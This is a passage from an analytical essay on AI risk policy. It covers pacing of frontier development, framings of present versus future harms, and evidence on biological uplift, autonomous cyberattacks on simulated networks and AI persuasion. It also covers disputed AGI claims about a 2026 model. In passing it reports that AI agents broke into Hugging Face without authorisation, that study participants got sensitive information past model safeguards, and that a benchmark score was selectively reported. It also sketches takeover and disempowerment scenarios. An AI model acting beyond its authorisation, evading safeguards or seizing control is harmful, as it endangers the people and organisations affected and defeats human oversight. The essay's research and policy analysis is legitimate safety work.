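The record since then is slightly better. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agrees with Amodei on the need to "pace the frontier". On 30 November 2026 Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones, and would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much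 Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a car driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, and says the driver has to stop rather than slow down a little.

A company can slow down without waiting for its rivals, as Anthropic has done, though only briefly and on its own terms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. If every participant has a reason to keep going, a checkpoint offers little protection unless governments enforce it.

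The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. More than 71,000 people have signed it. According to the Center for AI Safety, the signatories include five Nobel laureates and political figures from left and right. The Decoder quotes Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed, as saying that the proposal is only a demand for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense.

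### Why the argument doesn't depend on a definition

The statement is about systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, which is a much higher standard than AGI. But SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) reported it as a call to suspend work on AGI. Confusing the two would matter a great deal in a statute, but it does less to weaken the case for concern.

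Shah and colleagues use the 99th-percentile level of the "Levels of AGI" grid only as an illustration. They write that different abilities lead to different severe harms, so nobody can name a single level at which the dangers begin. Chan and colleagues base their case on the automation of AI research, and say that a system might be superhuman in some sciences but not at handling objects.

A model could therefore score badly on a test of AGI and still pose this danger. It would not need a sense of rhythm to plan an intrusion or improve its successor. Poor long-term memory would limit it more, unless the surrounding software made up for it. A model with a perfect score that only answered questions, one at a time, for people who checked its work would be less of a threat than thousands of unattended copies of a weaker model. A developer can change a model's autonomy and the number of copies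 running without changing its score.

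## The case against separating present risks from future ones

Several researchers reject the assumption that present and future risks form two separate groups, one of which should come first. Critics of AGI-based policy and people who fear AGI mostly share that assumption. Some of the researchers say the two labels combine different questions, and others say present harms could build up to a catastrophe. The first claim is much better supported than the second.

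### Four questions under two labels

In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that researchers mix up four questions when they use the terms "near-term" and "long-term": whether the danger comes from current AI systems or much more advanced ones, when the effects on society arrive, how certain and well understood those effects are, and how extreme they could be. All four are matters of degree. Some definitions use a different question for each term. One career guide defined near-term issues as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by how advanced the AI would have to be.

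A system already in use could have effects that last for generations, for instance if unfair algorithms entrench inequality. Prunkl and Whittlestone think researchers have neglected such questions because they fit under neither present nor future risks. They count most of their own work among these questions.

They do not discuss the three cases below, and the placements are rough.

| Case | Capability | Time of impact | Certainty | Severity |
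|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sexual deepfake of a real person | Exists now, in narrow image models | Immediate, and may last for the victim's lifetime | High | Grave for the victim, and widespread when many people do it |
| Help from a present model in making a pathogen | Exists now, if the help is good enough to matter | Perhaps months or years, because someone still has to do the laboratory work | Disputed | Possibly millions of deaths |
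| An AI system that does AI research unaided | More advanced than the agents of 2026, by an unknown margin | Perhaps soon, starting inside the developer, with effects that could be permanent | Low | Possibly the greatest of the three |

The deepfake case is near-term on almost every count, and the AI researcher case is mostly long-term. The pathogen case fits neither label because it resembles the deepfake case in capability but the AI researcher case in certainty and severity. A ministry with one team for current harms and another for AGI could reasonably assign it to either. Each team might also leave it to the other, and the ministry might find out too late.

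The labels also lead people to misunderstand each other's arguments. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that superhuman AI could threaten humanity, citing a survey in which experts did not expect such systems soon. But Bostrom's argument didn't require them to come soon. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, the two men really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem at that time.

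Classifying risks more clearly doesn't settle which ones to address first, though. The most certain problems are often not the most extreme ones, and Prunkl and Whittlestone suspect that this tension is a central cause of the divide. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Someone who agrees with him will still want to start with deepfakes. A classification also can't settle people's disagreement about whether they owe more to those alive today than to future generations.

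### How present harms might end in catastrophe

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that present and future risks are causally linked. An existential risk threatens human extinction or a decline from which humanity can't recover. Kasirzadeh calls such a risk "decisive" if it would come as one abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing the Earth's resources to pursue its goal. An "accumulative" risk builds up through many smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society, until a further shock that it might once have survived causes a permanent collapse. This could happen without superintelligence or AGI.

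Kasirzadeh illustrates it with a scenario set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made it nearly impossible for the public to agree on what is true. Criminals have hijacked household devices and joined them into botnets strong enough to attack power grids. Constant surveillance has made people distrust their governments and censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have replaced them.

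Then a cyberattack brings down power grids on three continents. Already unstable financial markets collapse, and people riot. Many of them believe the divisive stories that were circulating before the blackout, so officials struggle to restore order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. The blackout starts the disaster, but recovery depends on institutions that the earlier harms have weakened.

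The "deepfake defence" resembles an early step in this sequence, because doubt about genuine recordings weakens one way a society establishes facts. That is still very far from the end of civilisation.

One objection is that many civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and cites the COVID-19 pandemic as a local crisis that quickly disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks spread quickly, but it is also evidence against permanent collapse, because those economies kept working and most recovered.

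*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which cites Kasirzadeh, describes a related scenario that requires no final shock. In it, AI systems become better than human experts in one field after another, and people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state. It relies on more advanced AI than Kasirzadeh's scenario does, so it is less useful for connecting today's harms to a catastrophe.

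Kasirzadeh proposes different remedies for decisive and accumulative risks. Decisive risks would call for central control, with international monitoring similar to that for nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, separate bodies would monitor particular sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for threats to the whole banking system. This proposal still divides risks, but by how they would unfold rather than when they would arrive.

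### The ground between the camps

Lazar's complaint that both camps miss the risks in between is easier to defend, because it doesn't depend on a long chain of causes. It concerns the use of chatbot safety methods on agents built on language models. Training on ratings of a chatbot's answers works well because the ratings cover the behaviour developers want to improve. An agent also acts on the world, and Lazar sees no guarantee that the method will work as well for those actions and expects mistakes there to do more harm. The method could therefore fail even if models don't become much more intelligent.

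Lazar adds the political problem that a company training a model to refuse certain requests is, in effect, governing its users. He considers that power illegitimate on its face if nobody can inspect or directly control how the model balances its principles. The training is therefore both a safety measure, as one camp describes it, and an exercise of private power, as the other does.

In 2024 Lazar thought agents could not yet work reliably without supervision when the stakes were high. The break-in at Hugging Face two years later fits his middle ground fairly well, because the agents were not superintelligent but did more than repeat a familiar harm. But Lazar had in mind agents that people design to carry out attacks, whereas these agents acted without authorisation.

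This argument shows that two categories are too few, but not that deepfakes and superintelligence belong in the same one. A government could accept the whole argument and respond by adding a third category.

### What researchers study

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less synonyms until shortly before he joined OpenAI for a year in 2022 to work on safety. Häggström (2024) recounts that Aaronson then learned that the two communities "despise each other" and compared them to the rival Judean liberation groups in a Monty Python film. In this dispute, "ethics" usually means work on present harms such as discrimination, and "safety" means work on advanced systems.

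Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, tested whether safety research is about extinction. They searched two academic databases, added papers by following citations from 11 influential works, and narrowed nearly 2,800 results to 383, which they sorted into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning corrupted or unusual data that make a system fail. The smallest, on undesirable behaviour, contained the few papers that directly discussed existential risk. Most of the rest was ordinary engineering, such as making a classifier harder to fool or keeping a robot within set limits while it learns.

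The review is good evidence that people can do useful safety work without believing in AGI, but weaker evidence about what the safety community cares about. Its search closed on 1 November 2023 and favoured peer-reviewed work, so it missed most preprints and all of the online forums where much of the discussion of advanced AI takes place. Its search terms also included "robust", which naturally finds papers about noisy data.

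A later study suggests that most researchers ignore the other side. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to score how far each of 3,555 papers on ethics and safety engaged with the other field, and classed 95.4 per cent as disengaged. Only 32 papers openly attacked the other field, so the hostility that Aaronson joked about barely appears in the research. Disengagement doesn't necessarily reflect a feud, since a paper on noisy images has little reason to discuss discrimination.

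Co-authorship shows a similar separation. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve major conferences and found that over 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Researchers in most specialities write with their close colleagues, so this doesn't prove reluctance either. But when a problem needs knowledge of both fields, there may be few people who have worked with both.

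### What two rival forecasts have in common

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), a joint statement published on 12 November 2025, sets out eleven points of agreement between two groups with very different expectations. One group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and then transforms the world within years. The other group, Narayanan and Kapoor, expects decades of gradual change. Some members of the two groups had met at a workshop that July, where they spent two days looking for firm disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

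Both groups agree on several practical points that a legislator could adopt without deciding which forecast to believe. They say that alignment is unsolved, that nobody should rely on it as the last line of defence, and that current AI systems must not control critical systems on their own. They want independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also agree that secretly accelerating AI research would be dangerous, although Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it would lead to superintelligence.

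But the first two points still separate AI before "strong AGI" from AI after it. The signatories agree that AI is a normal technology before strong AGI and would not be one if strong AGI arrived within the next decade. They define strong AGI as systems that learn, adapt and work together at least as well as the best humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. They disagree about how developers would reach it. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would take long experience in the real world, which limits the pace, while the *AI 2027* authors gave median dates between 2030 and 2035. They also disagree about whether other controls would still work if alignment failed in such a system.

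The agreement is narrower than it may look. Both groups were arguing about the pace and effects of AI progress. None of the critics who wrote "Stochastic Parrots" signed it, and its eleven points don't cover discrimination or sexual deepfakes. It is also easier to agree on policies than on a view of the future. Narayanan and Kapoor explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find, and note that people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another.

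### Reasons to keep the division

A schoolgirl whose classmates are sharing a fake nude of her needs a platform to remove it, and perhaps a counsellor and the police. An expert on how agents evade monitoring can do little for her, and few people who run a victims' helpline could audit an AI laboratory. She also deserves help whether or not her case contributes to some later collapse. Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social risks have existential implications. If officials ranked present harms by how much they might contribute to a catastrophe, hers would probably rank low.

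Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour cooperation, also see advantages in separation. Two communities can pursue independent lines of research that would be weakened if they were forced together, and researchers who stay out of the quarrel may protect their funding from political disputes. But separation also leaves problems that fall between the two fields unstudied, and each field reinvents the other's ideas. They therefore recommend joint work on shared problems, such as transparency, and leave open whether the communities or their philosophies should merge. Joint work seems sensible for the pathogen and agent cases, which need several kinds of expertise, but unnecessary for much of the rest.

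A combined agenda may also lose whichever part has less prestige or political support. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a change the department responsible called a "reset" in a press release (DSIT, 2025). The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech" (Fortune, 2025). The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes critics who saw a turn from safety towards national security, although the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work would not change.

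The institute dropped bias from its remit but kept other present harms. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) listed fraud and child sexual abuse among its concerns, along with cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. The division was therefore between security and fairness, not between present and future risks. The institute's chair also said that it had focused on security from the start. If so, there was less of a merger to undo. The episode supports the worry that a broad remit can shrink, but a separate body for bias might have fared no better, since ministers could have closed it.

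The accumulative argument, which offers the strongest reason to merge the two agendas, also lacks measured evidence. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that nobody has yet modelled the feedback between the harms properly or worked out how to calculate their combined risk. Later work has mostly elaborated the idea. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws a flowchart in which AI takes people's jobs until they can't afford basic needs, but the chart comes from a scenario and not from data. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) offers "plausible routes" by which everyday use might add up to serious harm. Its explanation for the missing evidence is reasonable, since harm of this kind may build up without any single event that clearly breaks a rule. But that also makes the claim hard to disprove. (Decisive scenarios have no measurements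 behind them either.)

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in Kasirzadeh's scenario each harm makes the others worse and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries, but when citizens resist surveillance, governments respond with more of it. Real societies sometimes do better, as the quick restrictions on Grok suggest. Jedlička thinks conflict over the expected arrival of advanced AI could itself be among the largest disruptions, and doesn't conclude that resistance will keep everyone safe.

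Researchers could test parts of the chain separately. An experiment could measure whether people who have seen many deepfakes trust genuine news less, and historians could check whether places with little trust in officials coped worse with past blackouts or epidemics. If either link proved weak, there would be less reason to treat a faked video as a step towards collapse, but the person in the video would still need help.

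## Whether severe misuse requires general intelligence

A voice cloner is enough to commit telephone fraud, but it is less clear that such limited tools could help anyone make a pathogen, break into a well-protected network or change the minds of thousands of people. Researchers have tested AI models on all three tasks, using exams and one large laboratory trial in biology, complete attacks on simulated networks in cybersecurity, and experiments on several thousand people for persuasion.

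### A virology exam

The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, tests knowledge of laboratory methods and of what to do when an experiment goes wrong. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), 172 of its 279 questions require images, so a text-only model could attempt fewer than 40 per cent of them. Virologists wrote the questions and left out explicitly hazardous material. The test therefore covers knowledge that legitimate virologists need and an attacker might also want, but it does not measure the ability to carry out an attack.

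*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the exam. Each question lists four to ten statements, and the candidate has to pick out all the true ones. Expert virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question, could consult anything except colleagues and language models, and averaged 21.1 per cent on the text-only part. The best model of 2025 outperformed 94 per cent of the experts, even on questions from their own specialities.

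That score understates how much virologists know. Someone who judges each statement correctly 80 per cent of the time will get all seven statements in a question right only about 21 per cent of the time. With 90 per cent accuracy on each statement, that rises to about 48 per cent. Because the format magnifies modest differences in knowledge, a model can beat nearly all the experts without knowing vastly more than they do.

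### Novices at a computer and in a laboratory

Misuse depends on uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with an AI model than without it. Zhang and colleagues measured uplift on eight sets of biology problems that people can solve at a computer, including the virology test. Novices who could use models from mid-2025 were about four times as accurate as novices who had only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The study was small, with 57 participants, only ten of whom did the written and multiple-choice problems. Almost 90 per cent of participants reported little trouble getting sensitive information out of the models despite their safeguards.

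Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this advantage survives in a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Participants received goals and safety training but no instructions, and the people judging the results did not know who had used AI.

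The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five people without them (6.6 per cent). This is no evidence that the models helped, and only weak evidence that they didn't. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 per cent. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

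Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results of all five tasks after the trial. They estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Models may therefore have hindered people slightly or helped them substantially, but a fourfold gain like the one at the computer looks unlikely. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. That extra progress would matter to an attacker who had more than eight weeks.

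### Why a high score may not help a novice

Exam questions are well framed and written in technical language, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask, supply the relevant details and notice when the answer is wrong. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using the same kind of model, so the novices did not benefit from some of the models' ability. In the laboratory, 40 per cent of the people with models never uploaded an image, although images are central to most of the virology test. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it is easier to copy a technique after watching someone do it.

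The models also gave bad advice. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' chats and notebooks for a task that began with a choice people could make entirely at the computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 of them went on to use materials and a method that could have worked. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate among those with a workable plan rises from 21 to 41 per cent. Rodriguez and colleagues say that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

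This weakens the most reassuring interpretation of the trial, which is that biology depends on "tacit knowledge", the practical skill people acquire only by working in a laboratory. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that officials rely too much on that barrier. The trial partly supports this argument. More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard for untrained people. But very few people in either group completed all the core tasks, even though they did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Jia and Rodriguez both write for SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation whose researchers helped create the virology test, so they have some stake in the test's relevance.

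### Later models, and narrow ones

The trial ended in August 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with newer models. In September 2026, The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were adding biological tests, access controls and other safeguards, and that their executives increasingly expected biology to be the next field, after cybersecurity, to need securing. Dawn Bloxwich of Google DeepMind told the newspaper that the information someone uses to create a bioweapon is also what others use to create a vaccine. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety, who also worked on the study by Zhang and colleagues, said he anticipated a major disruption or even "a real societal-scale bioweapon incident" within a year. These statements concern what may happen and don't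 measure how much current models help.

Other experts are less worried about chatbots. The Stanford biologist Drew Endy, for example, thinks models like Claude have so far had a fairly limited effect on the risk, according to a Greek article on enikos.gr about a *New York Times* analysis. The article also says that some of the suspicious requests about pathogens that Anthropic received seem to have come from state laboratories. A trial of novices can't measure how much a model helps people in such laboratories, who already have equipment and training and would be better at spotting its errors.

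The same analysis finds greater risk in models trained directly on DNA and other biological data. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used two such models to design complete genomes, 16 of which produced working viruses that infect and kill bacteria. The article says a fairly small model can do this work if it has good biological data. A genome model is a narrow tool that can't hold a conversation, and it would fail every definition of AGI. It would also be of little use to a novice, who wouldn't know what to do with the sequence it produced.

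### Cyberattack

A simulated network is much closer to a real target than a virology exam is to a laboratory, because real cyberattacks also happen on computers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) builds such networks and lets models try to take them over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* covers "The Last Ones", a simulation of a small, weakly defended company's network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model had succeeded in six of ten attempts. It had also completed an attack on a second network, modelled on industrial systems, in three of ten.

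AISI then spent five months building a harder network, "Zero Energy", with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that both OpenAI models had beaten it without human help. According to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, the newer model succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and the older one in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every time. AISI calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

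The test was easier than a real attack because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a setup error let the models reach internal systems from the start. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) adds that the network was small and had no real users or cloud services, unlike those of most organisations. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advised on the design, warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. The July break-in at Hugging Face had already shown that agents can get into a real company.

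OpenAI reached a similar view of GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) designated it the company's first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. A model qualifies if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. OpenAI initially restricted the model's most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers.

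OpenAI was judging its own product, and a reputation for dangerous power can be good advertising. But the designation delayed the release and obliged the company to add safeguards, and AISI's later results support the designation. Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, gives a more mixed picture. It reports that on one set of tests against real software and hardware, the model solved 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, so the difficulty labels must be fairly rough. The model solved none in the top tier, and neither did GPT-5.6 Sol.

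OpenAI's restrictions may not help for long. AISI's work suggests that models anyone can download lag the leading models by four to six months, so Haigh expects them to match Astra's cyber abilities during 2027. A general model able to attack a network would then be as hard to recall as a voice-cloning tool is now.

### Persuasion

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first published in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with increasingly skilled human persuaders in four experiments. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or AI persuader, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations in the first experiment typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI model about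 a neutral topic.

The study was designed to give the human debaters a chance. All had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. They chose the issues, had eight hours of paid preparation and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Some tried again after another eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place.

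| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI model or to canvassers from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

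The AI seems to have won mainly by saying more. Its replies averaged 294 words and started almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants were poor at noticing when a persuader made things up.

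In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants from the first three experiments again, typically ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither kind of fundraiser still influenced a new decision about donating. Outside a paid study, few people would spend 14 minutes reading political arguments from a stranger. The experiments are therefore good evidence that AI can out-argue experts in writing, but much weaker evidence that it could swing an election.

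Fraud is different because the victim only has to believe the story until the payment goes through. Hackenburg and colleagues list scams among the possible misuses but did not test any. A request to support a well-known charity arouses less suspicion than a request for bank details.

This kind of persuasion doesn't appear to need anything close to AGI. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites earlier large experiments in which a model's persuasiveness depended mainly on the facts in its replies, rather than on its size or how closely it tailored its message to the listener. A persuader does need to be fluent and to know, or convincingly invent, plenty of facts. Voice cloners lack both abilities, but ordinary chatbots have had them for years.

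### How severity relates to generality

Sexual deepfakes and voice fraud clearly can do serious harm without AGI. An image editor or a voice cloner is enough, and neither counts as AGI under any plausible definition. The Grok episode doesn't change this, because narrower image models could already produce sexual deepfakes.

The claim is less secure for cyberattack, where the strongest results come from the most general models. Those models are also the newest and among the most expensive to develop, so it is hard to know how much generality contributes to their success. The fairest test would compare Astra with a model of similar size and training cost that could do little except attack networks, but nobody has published such a comparison. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Astra improved at coding and cybersecurity together. That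 hints that strong software skills may matter more than breadth, and a system could have those skills while being poor at most other jobs.

Whether Astra's attacks count as harm "without AGI" therefore depends on the definition. The "Levels of AGI" grid classifies even the chatbots of 2023 as "Emerging" AGI, so by that definition a form of AGI carried out the attacks on Zero Energy. Under OpenAI's charter, the attacks would count as harm without AGI unless Astra could also outperform people at most economically valuable work, which a test of network security can't establish. People may therefore agree on everything Astra did and still disagree about whether catastrophic misuse requires AGI.

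Generality seems to matter most when a harm requires many different skills and the person behind it has few of them. A telephone fraudster may lack only the right voice, which a narrow tool can supply. Taking over a network requires many different skills in sequence, but a model can use all of them through a computer, and Astra did so without human help. Making a pathogen also requires many skills, but a novice has to do some of the work by hand, and the models of 2025 helped only a little with that. A trained team in a state laboratory might lack only a design. If that team used a narrow genome model, it could be more dangerous than if it used the best general assistant.

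## Whether the models of 2026 are approaching general intelligence

The September 2026 release of GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model that took over AISI's hardened network, led two of the industry's best-known executives to say that AGI had arrived. Astra does extremely well by one definition of AGI, and nobody has properly tested it by several others. It is therefore now hard to defend the general claim that present models are still far from AGI, which much of the debate about risk assumes.

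### Two announcements and no test

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, presented Astra to reporters on 3 September. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), he said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Goldstuck's *AI is now superior to humans* reports that he called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" when reporters pressed him, and that OpenAI's launch page doesn't declare Astra to be AGI. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman said OpenAI had once expected everyone to recognise the moment AGI arrived, but that it hadn't happened that way. He thought the model to cross most people's threshold for AGI might be Astra, the one before it or the one after.

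Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived". He credited Astra and promised 400,000 more of the chips used for AI, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution the same day. Huang had made similar declarations twice before (Roytburg, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, 2026). In March he defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company, but his September post didn't mention that test, and no AI system is known to have passed it.

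Both men have money at stake, since OpenAI sells the model and Nvidia sells the chips it was trained on. Still, Brockman presumably knows Astra better than most of his critics do, so his opinion deserves some weight. A few days later, the AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal on the subject, noted that neither man had named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. Nobody can check their claims without these, which is a larger problem than their financial interest.

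### What Astra did on ARC-AGI-3

The best evidence for the two executives' view comes from ARC-AGI-3, the latest of Chollet's tests of learning efficiency. It places a system in a turn-based game without instructions, so the system has to explore, work out the goal, infer the rules and plan its moves. People can solve all the games, but the models tested in the spring scored close to zero.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives Astra's best results as 62.7 per cent with the standard test software, or "harness", and 99.9 per cent with another harness, called the Provider Adapter. The standard harness gives every company's model the same plain interface. The model can keep notes from one request to the next, but loses the rest of its reasoning. The Provider Adapter preserves that hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

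ARC Prize ran both versions at six settings, which control how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, Astra's reasoning setting hardly affects its score. Astra does better with reasoning set to "none" and its earlier work preserved than with maximum reasoning and only its notes. The two headline scores, which are 37 points apart, come from different reasoning settings. When both are set to "high", the gap is 45 points.

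Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that a draft sent to journalists gave Astra's score as 98.6 per cent and that OpenAI's website later gave 99.9, a change that made some observers suspicious. Both figures are in the table of ARC Prize's results, so OpenAI seems to have switched to a better setting rather than altered a result. Reporting the best of several runs still overstates a model's usual performance. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, attributed OpenAI's shifting figures to "benchmaxxing", which means rerunning a test with small changes in search of the highest score.

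Which score to use depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models fairly, and believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. The adapter's higher score better shows what Astra can do with the features its developer designed for it. It also seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, who are allowed to keep their train of thought during a test. The disagreement over whether an AGI test should count memory tools is similar.

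Astra also learned quickly. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and for each level took the median number of moves among those who finished it. With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra beat this median on 96 per cent of levels, and on average it needed about half as many moves. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage here even after AI could solve the games.

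But counting moves measures only what a player learns during the game, not how much preparation the player needed. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who worked on AGI before companies took up the term, told Musser that a truly intelligent system shouldn't need to read the entire internet first. He expects such a system to have read far less than a person and to learn better. This demanding standard is close to Chollet's original definition, which takes built-in knowledge into account.

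ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not call Astra AGI. When it launched the test, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games have fixed rules and goals and a narrow format, while real life is much messier. The computer scientist Toby Walsh told the Australian Computer Society that the test covers one specific part of AGI, and that the "general" in the name probably means there will never be a single test.

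### Other tests and other verdicts

Astra's improvement over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was uneven. Live Science reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave both models 61 on its general index, and that Astra did worse at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. The clearest gains were in operating a computer, though the figures for these come from OpenAI itself. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests this skill, and took about 40 minutes per task. Sol scored 65.7 per cent and took 75 minutes. On AutomationBench, which tests multi-step business tasks, the score rose from 18.1 to 41.4 per cent.

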